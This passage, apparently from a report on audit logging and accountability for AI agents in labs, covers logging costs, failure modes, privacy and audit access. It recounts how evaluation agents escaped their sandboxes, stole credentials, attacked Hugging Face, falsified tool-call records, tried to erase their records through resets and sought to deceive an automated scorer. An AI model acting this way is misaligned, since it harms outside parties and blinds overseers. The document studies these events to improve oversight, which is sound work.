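| Approval by a person (20 seconds) | 5 hours 33 minutes |

Hardly anyone would ask a person to approve every call, though. If one call in 100 needs approval, the waiting falls to 200 seconds. Speed is a good reason not to ask about everything, but it is a weak reason not to ask about the few actions that could do serious damage. Delays are longer when nobody is there to answer. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the agent can sit idle for up to five minutes while it waits for a reply.

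Other systems give similar results. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, including 6.8 for the policy check and only 1.2 for hashing and writing the record. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports a median of 53 milliseconds per call, or less than a minute over 1,000 calls.

How well these systems would work across a whole laboratory is less certain. Anthropic's monitor checked about a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 370 a second. In *AuditWeave* (2026), protection against tampering made recording 93 times slower, but a single processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second, which leaves plenty of room even for busy periods. But *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which measured about 174 microseconds per request on one laptop, makes no claim about thousands of agents working at once. *Human–AI Interactions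 as First-Class Data* (2026) found that recording overhead grew with the number of simultaneous requests, although it stayed within 25 milliseconds.

Percentages can mislead when a recorder mainly adds a fixed delay. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites measured delays of 4.56 seconds in one setting and 2.19 seconds in another, regardless of how much work followed. A 4.56-second delay is trivial in a six-hour session, but it makes a ten-second task about 46% longer.

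### Writing before or after the action

Yu's design for agent software writes two log entries for each action, one before it and one after. A laboratory that writes only the first can't tell from that entry whether the action succeeded. If it writes only the second, a crash may leave no record of the action.

Many systems also buffer their entries, holding them in memory and saving them in groups so that the agent can continue without waiting. But if a logger saves its buffer every five seconds, a crash can destroy up to five seconds of entries, which may include the command that caused the crash. A buffer can also overflow. KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, a training course on Kubernetes (software that runs computing clusters), describes configurations that drop events because the buffers can't keep up.

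Logging events in batches can also concentrate the delay in a few of them. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) sealed their log after every 100 events. The median event took about 48 microseconds, but the 99th percentile was about 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepared and signed a summary at each seal. In a real deployment, they would send that summary in the background.

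Kubernetes lets an administrator choose among three logging modes, which are listed in Debian's copy of the source file *audit.go*. In "batch" mode, the cluster saves log entries in groups while work continues. In "blocking" mode, it waits for the entry to be saved before answering a request. "Blocking-strict" mode does the same, but also fails the request if logging fails when the request arrives.

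Waiting for each log entry to save slows agents only slightly. A database write of 6.34 milliseconds adds about six seconds to 1,000 calls. The serious drawback of strict logging is that agents can't work when the log is down. If 30,000 agents depend on one logging service and it fails for ten minutes, the laboratory loses 5,000 agent-hours.

### When the logging service fails

HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that Vault, a program that stores passwords and other credentials, doesn't answer a request if none of its enabled logs can record it, because "ignoring auditing failures opens an avenue for attack". HashiCorp recommends running several logs so that Vault can continue if one reports an error. But each extra log could also hang without reporting an error, and every request would then wait for it.

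Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, makes the opposite choice. By default, an error in his recorder never stops the agent. This suits an engineer who records for debugging and would rather lose the recording than the work. It is dangerous if an agent can cause the error, for instance by filling the disk, because the agent can then continue unrecorded.

US government security standards allow a system either to stop or to keep running when logging fails. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a control that requires an organisation to alert named staff to the failure and then take further action of its choosing, such as shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records or no longer recording. A stricter version, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires a full shutdown, a partial one or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of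 logging exists.

A reduced mode seems best for a laboratory, because the value of a record depends on the action. One possible division is:

| Action | When to save the record | If the log is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary files, searching text | In groups, afterwards | Continue for a few minutes and alert someone |
| Editing files under version control | In groups, afterwards | Continue, since Git keeps the earlier versions |
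| Reading confidential data | Before the action | Refuse |
| Deleting jobs, sending data outside, changing permissions | Before the action, with the result added after | Refuse |

Reading confidential data belongs with the strict cases because the log is the only trace it leaves. An engineer can still find the changed file after a bad edit, but if the log of a read is missing, the lab may never learn that the agent saw the data.

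Calls that must wait for a database write should also be rare. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, an agent would wait 8 times in 1,000 calls, for a total of about 50 milliseconds. So there is little reason to risk losing records of irreversible calls to save time.

### How much storage a laboratory needs

Published sizes for log entries count only part of the data a reviewer needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 272 bytes per event for plain logging and 512 with all their protections, using mostly synthetic events. *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports 1,168 bytes per request, but this excludes text the system already keeps elsewhere. Full sessions are far larger because they contain everything the agent read and wrote.

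The estimate below assumes one billion tool calls a month, the number of decisions Anthropic's monitor checked in August. It also assumes each call adds 20 kilobytes of new text, a model's full input at each step averages 400 kilobytes, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Compression would lower the totals and backup copies would raise them.

| What the laboratory keeps | Added each month | After a year | Monthly cost after a year |
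|---|---|---|---|
| Short event records (512 bytes) | 0.5 TB | 6 TB | about $120 |
| Full text, each message stored once | 20 TB | 240 TB | $4,800 |
| The model's full input at every step | 400 TB | 4,800 TB | $96,000 |

The last row is much larger because an agent's input at each step repeats most of the session so far. A laboratory can avoid this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages the model received at each step.

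None of these sums looks large compared with the cost of running 30,000 agents. Saved models could take up more space than the text. A copy of a 100-billion-parameter model takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,200 copies would take up as much space as the year's full text.

The expense of logging depends on more than the number of bytes stored. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies provenance links, which show what each action depended on, as the most expensive fields to record and query at scale. Leaving them out saves money but may make investigations more expensive.

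A few very long outputs can also take up a disproportionate amount of space. HashiCorp notes that a response that lists a large collection can be tens of megabytes, and Vault can replace the list with a count of its entries. In an agent's log, this might remove information a reviewer needs. Suppose Maya's agent listed the cluster's jobs before it deleted job 8812. The shortened entry would show that the list contained 400 jobs, but not whether Tom was listed as the job's owner.

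### What summaries lose

Tiered retention keeps recent records complete and in fast storage, then moves them to cheaper storage or shortens them as they age. A laboratory might keep full sessions searchable for three months and in slow, cheap storage for two years, and keep short event records for longer. It would exempt from this schedule any sessions linked to an incident, a disputed result or a released model. The law may require longer periods for some records.

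Replacing full sessions with summaries is risky because investigators often have questions that nobody anticipated when designing the summary. "The agent freed 64 GPUs by removing idle jobs" may be a fair summary of Maya's session, but it omits the two blocked attempts, the wording of the request to Tom and the evidence that his job was idle. If an AI model wrote the summary, nobody can check it once the original is gone.

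The hash of a deleted session is useful only if another copy is found, because it can then confirm that the copy is genuine. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if every copy is lost, the hash proves only that a record existed.

Moving full text to slow storage costs little by the estimates above, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete the text after 90 days and keep only summaries.

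### Secrets and conversations

An engineer working with an agent may paste in a password, describe an unpublished method or complain about a colleague. The log combines such material from many engineers, so an intruder could find more there than in any one engineer's files. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. They mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as remedies, but don't establish which keep the evidence good enough for an audit.

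Logging less detail is the simplest remedy. KubeDojo warns that fully logging requests for stored secrets can copy the secrets into the audit log. But if the log contains only basic facts about each request, a reviewer may see that somebody changed an agent's permissions but not what changed. Kubernetes therefore lets administrators set the level of detail for each kind of request.

To protect credentials while keeping its logs searchable, Vault replaces most text values with a keyed hash, a code calculated from the value and a secret key. An investigator who knows that a particular login token has leaked can use Vault to calculate the token's hash, then search the log for matches. But she can't read a credential she doesn't already have, or search for part of one. Vault also leaves numbers unhashed, and if an administrator disables a log, investigators can no longer search its old entries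 this way.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events in a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. This works only if the auditor accepts keys to individual events, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key for every event in it. An automated monitor that reads whole sessions needs the keys to all of them, so encryption protects against stolen disks and curious colleagues but not against whoever controls the monitor.

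Encryption also lets a laboratory erase data without breaking the hash chain. If Maya asks the laboratory to erase a message about her health, it can destroy the message's key and leave the hash in place. The batch key could recreate that key, so the laboratory must first protect the other events in the batch with new keys and then destroy the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies privacy law everywhere.

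They also exclude the model's reasoning from their log, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to record it. The second reason doesn't apply to a laboratory that runs its own models, and its reviewers would lose useful leads if the log left the reasoning out.

The effect on candour is harder to measure, because people who avoid a log leave little trace in it. An engineer who expects her manager to read her sessions may stop asking an agent whether the manager's plan makes sense. She may also move the work to an unmonitored tool, which harms both the audit trail and the research. A laboratory could reduce the problem by telling staff who reads the logs and why, and by barring the use of logs in performance reviews. It could also keep private advice out of the audit log and record only sessions in which an agent can change something. But if Maya planned the deletion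 in a private chat and then gave her agent a one-line command, the log would not include her reasons.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. If only a security team can open the sessions, Tom can't find out for himself why his job disappeared, and the engineers who could explain an odd command may never see it. A reasonable arrangement would let people read their own sessions, let job owners read the entries that affect their jobs, and require a stated reason for any other access.

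The laboratory should also record what the reviewers read, because they have access to everybody's work. Each entry would name the reviewer, the session and the reason for opening it, and another team would check a sample. This makes it harder to browse a colleague's conversations unnoticed, but it may also make reviewers reluctant to follow a hunch they can't yet justify. Because the access log would show who was under investigation, the people whose sessions are under review shouldn't be able to read it until the inquiry ends.

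### Benefits to ordinary work

Logs are also useful outside investigations. *Building an internal agent* describes how one company improved its agent logs in three stages. At first, the logs went to a cloud service where many engineers didn't know to look. The company then posted each run's configuration, tools and a link to its log in a chat channel, but answering basic questions still took a lot of searching. A commercial tool that displays each step made the problems easy to find, and many reported bugs turned out to be ambiguous instructions. This is one engineer's account without measurements, but a laboratory would probably want such logs even if it never held an audit.

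Well-organised records make searches faster. In one test with a planted failure, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. At a minute per match, checking all the text search results would take well over an hour, compared with a minute for the field search. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in real incidents.

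A log that takes few resources to produce can create more work for whoever has to interpret it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) discusses failures of The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The system's logs recorded what had run but not where the reasoning went wrong, and people spent hours piecing together the decisions by hand.

The debugging benefits offset only part of the expense of an audit trail. An engineer fixing today's bug doesn't need a signed record, the approver's name or a copy that lasts two years, so these are an added expense for the laboratory.

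Fewer interruptions also have value. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Developers who chose auto mode may have been more productive already, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the increase wouldn't show that the team had maintained accountability. The number of pull requests measures output, and a team could ship more of them while losing track of who asked for each change. If total review time stays the same, 25% more pull requests leave 20% less time for each.

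A laboratory could test accountability directly by drawing 100 merged changes from each mode and giving the records to a reviewer who had no part in the changes. For each change, the reviewer would try to establish who requested it, what the agent did, who or what approved it and whether the approval followed the rules. Auto mode might do better on this test, because a reviewer can learn more from a recorded verdict by a known version of a classifier than from a click that took one second.

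## What the records showed after the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them got out of their sandboxes, communicated through an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion was at its worst from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Nobody had watched the agents do this, so their part in it had to be reconstructed from records.

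### How OpenAI traced the attack

On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the link emerged. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and its investigators had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

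OpenAI's records pointed to agents with stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's pointed to an intruder. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing them.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. By its account, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

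Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In June, software recorded the activity, a monitor flagged it and people investigated it. The failure was in the decision that followed, 23 days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

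OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company is judging with hindsight. The failure in June was in the response, so a more relevant change is that staff must now pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

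The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. They asked what the agents did, how the agents reasoned and worked together, and whether the agents hid their actions. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

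Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts (session records) that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them all.

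The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

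GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and once described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. They didn't catch it lying but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Using another developer's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest but required OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

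This matters more for judgements about how well the agents coordinated or how deceptive they were than for findings such as which agent posted a particular message, which anyone with the data can check. The judgements are much harder to check, and in making them the investigators relied heavily on material that GPT-5.6 Sol selected.

### What the investigators could establish

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could follow the attack's main steps day by day, and OpenAI's report provides a partial check on when those steps happened.

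| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |

The times in the two reports agree closely, but they aren't fully independent because the investigators took some technical details from timelines that OpenAI and Hugging Face had prepared. Wijk and colleagues mention two credentials that the agents found on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

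A larger disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The second explanation seems better supported, because the agents had little reason to steal answers they could already produce by then. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, although OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

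Both reports link the misconduct to tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these.

The investigators also looked for agents that had thought of warning a person. They found three to six that briefly considered it and none that tried. The finding that none tried depends on how complete the records are, since even one missing transcript could contain an attempt.

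### What the gaps left open

Wijk and colleagues are frank about what was missing. The table pairs each gap with the question that it leaves unsettled.

| Gap in the records | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Individual actions have no recorded times | When two agents acted close together, which went first? |
| Most transcripts lack some activity, and some end early | What did those agents do in the missing parts? |
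| The transcripts cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board | Did the remainder include anything important? |
| Some tool-call records are false | Did each command run as the transcript shows? |
| OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July | Had agents altered or deleted messages by then? |
| Almost no transcripts date from before 7 July | How did the agents' methods develop in June? |
| The main model was unavailable for tests | Would it have done something worse in other circumstances? |

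#### Times and missing activity

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the current time, such as in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between.

They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. Because known times tend to cluster, the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without any. The method is good enough to reconstruct the course of a day, but it couldn't reliably establish the order of events in a case like Tom's, where the approval came 27 seconds before the deletion.

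To estimate how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages and only the likely agent for another six. They infer that the transcripts include the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 95% to 100%. For the share of messages whose actions appear in the transcripts, the interval is about 86% to 97%. The sample would also miss agents that took part without using the main board, though the investigators' other searches suggest that little communication took place elsewhere.

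Some activity disappeared because the agents' computing environments occasionally reset, which rolled both the transcript and the agent's memory back to an earlier point. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember. Other agents tried to cause a reset to erase part of their record. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful attempt might have erased the evidence that it happened.

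At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know. A closing log entry recording which person or program ended each run would have shown whether they were right. If a person ended the runs, a reviewer would want to know what that person had noticed.

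#### False and altered records

Agents had falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Wijk and colleagues describe all the cases they found as small and obvious tests, apparently meant for the automated scorer and not for human readers. They can't rule out subtler cases, and their search missed at least one they knew about.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts that the investigators read. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI means only that nobody changed an entry after the software had written it. In the second case, the log would still contain false entries, and only a second record that the agents could not reach could show what really ran.

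By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that hosted the board. OpenAI copied the board a day later, so agents could have changed the messages first. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, because earlier attempts to delete messages had failed and agents had little reason to try. But the investigators had no transcripts from those last days to check this against.

The investigators saw even fewer records from June, because OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July and the new one started without the old messages. They read one transcript from before that date and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist for a later inquiry.

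### Was the access wide enough?

OpenAI arguably controlled too much for the investigation to count as independent. It set the dates, selected the first transcripts and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators couldn't search its systems themselves or question the main model. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

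Wijk and colleagues give a more favourable account. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and allowed them to process up to ten times as much text as before. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes, and they stand by those conclusions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

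After the first visit, the investigators proposed using a much broader set of data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, so the investigators continued with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI staff had selected. On the second visit, they checked 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could inspect.

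The investigators learned only on that third visit that agents had falsified records. The original selection had missed this major finding, and OpenAI corrected the problem after the investigators measured it. But they could return only because OpenAI invited them. A less cooperative company could have ended the inquiry after two days, leaving a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

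The access was wide enough to establish most of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It didn't extend to why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, and the public has only the company's own explanation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, which limited each agent to one intended method, but don't reproduce them, so outsiders can't check how clear that limit was.

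### What METR recommends for later investigations

In late July, just before the first visit, METR had set out what such an inquiry would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The investigations would establish what happened and which safeguards were active, and examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause.

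METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was one of these narrower inquiries. The middle column of the table below compares it with the access METR asked for, and the last column lists what a laboratory would need to have kept beforehand.

| Access METR recommends | Access in August | What to keep in advance |
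|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only | A sealed copy of each model version, its settings, and an isolated place to run it |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct events | Most of the transcripts, without times for each action | A time for every action, records that survive a reset, and saved copies of the test environment |
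| Interview staff | Nine researchers | A note of each important decision, made at the time |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope | Training sessions, linked to the models they produced |

In the first row, OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just helped attack another company, but doing so meant that nobody could test it. A laboratory could decide in advance who may unlock such a model and prepare an environment without network connections where they can study it.

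OpenAI searched its records of past training and found that agents' out-of-bounds probing of their environments had increased over part of one run used to train the main model. The Decoder reports that METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. To do this, a laboratory would need the original data, the training code and settings, and enough computing power to retrain the model.

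The other records take much less storage and staff time to keep. A timestamp takes a few bytes per action, and the on-call staff could have written down in a few minutes why they let the run continue on 27 June. If they are interviewed in August, they will be relying on memory and will already know how it ended.

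## Who can demand the records

If only the engineers who run an evaluation can open its log, they decide whether anyone else learns that an agent misbehaved, and reporting it may mean admitting a mistake of their own. In Bovens's terms, they are both the actor and the forum. OpenAI's on-call staff may have had good reasons to let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert, but nobody can test that judgement without opening the same log and questioning them.

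### Internal audit

An internal auditor works for the company but not for the managers under review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work in an AI laboratory. A chief audit executive proposes a plan of reviews, the board of directors approves it, and the auditors report their findings directly to the board. Banks and listed companies already do this. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that anyone at AI developers gives comparable assurance about company-wide controls, as opposed to tests of particular models.

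They divide possible audits into three levels. The questions in this table apply their scheme to agent records.

| Level | Example question | Cost | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the session records support the model's safety scores? | High | Fast |
| System | Does every deleted job appear in the log, with its owner's approval? | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Who may let a run continue after a serious alert? | Low | Slowly |

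System-level logs seem the best place to start, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed. An auditor could sample 50 deletions from the cluster controller's record and look for each one in the session logs. A missing entry would be a finding even if the deletion was harmless.

Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year will release about three models between audits. More frequent audits stay current but take more of the safety team's time.

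The company also has to decide who the auditors are and what they may see. Outside auditors look more independent, while employees pose less risk to confidential information. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists and give each only the access they need. The most sensitive material could stay in a "clean room", a controlled environment for reading it.

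All of this is inferred from auditing standards, not from a trial in a laboratory. Reporting to the board also makes it harder for a manager to hide a finding, but the board can still keep it from everyone else.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and can see its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access".

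Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack came from models still in development. Those tests also show little about whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents, or what staff do after an alert.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose from an unwelcome finding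 than a nonprofit that funds its own work.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers | OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may interview |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
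| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for six weeks from early December | May not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements will let outsiders read real agent records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR can sample session records and misalignment monitoring records from the chosen run and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will get a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs.

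But this access isn't comparable to an employee's, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This is a serious gap for anyone reviewing decisions. If the on-call staff discussed the June alert there, the messages may be the only record from the time that gives their reasons. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

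Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that and explain how that limits the conclusions, but readers won't know whether the missing information matters.

Employees may be wary of talking anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage other staff from speaking freely.

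Control over publication has been contentious at both companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this misdescribed some of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

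Under its terms, Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings without redactions. The committee can therefore see any evidence that OpenAI's managers remove from the public version. But OpenAI decides which records Transluce sees. That choice can matter more than redaction, as METR and Redwood found when the first transcripts OpenAI selected for them left out most of the relevant activity.

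### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logs, but only for "high-risk" AI systems:

- Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
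- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Article 21 also lets the authorities demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

Six months is rather short, given that Anthropic's search in August turned up an incident from January.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

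Even then, the Act's logging rules will hardly apply to a laboratory's coding agents, because writing software isn't on the high-risk list. Two research exemptions narrow the rules further. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. An unreleased model in an ordinary internal evaluation therefore falls outside the logging rules. A coding agent that the company also sells fits neither exemption well, but it still isn't high-risk.

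The program that reads the logs could count as high-risk, because the high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a laboratory used its session monitor to rate engineers in Europe, the monitor itself might need an Article 12 log.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents and evaluating models, with access to source code if necessary. This is probably the strongest legal power any authority in Europe has over a laboratory's records, though it covers the model and its documentation and doesn't oblige anyone to log each tool call.

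The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to keep records of their safety processes and key decisions for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five. For an investigator, the duty to record key decisions may be the most valuable part of the Code. Commitment 8 also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that they manage systemic risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could fill this role, but the Code leaves the choice to the company.

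### State laws and the White House accord

American state laws on the most advanced models rely on reports and audits.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report on risks and safety incidents, but it doesn't require agent logs or an outside audit. Developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and they generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, so information can reach the authorities without the company's consent.

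New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on reports. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. Audits can improve logs indirectly, because a laboratory that can't show its auditor what its agents did will have trouble with the audit even if no incident has occurred. The size of the improvement will depend on whether auditors test the underlying records or mostly read the company's policies.

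A report to a regulator is a summary that the company writes, so it will omit any incident the company's monitors missed. The regulator can't discover the omission by reading the report, but an auditor who samples the logs might.

The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord has no legal force.

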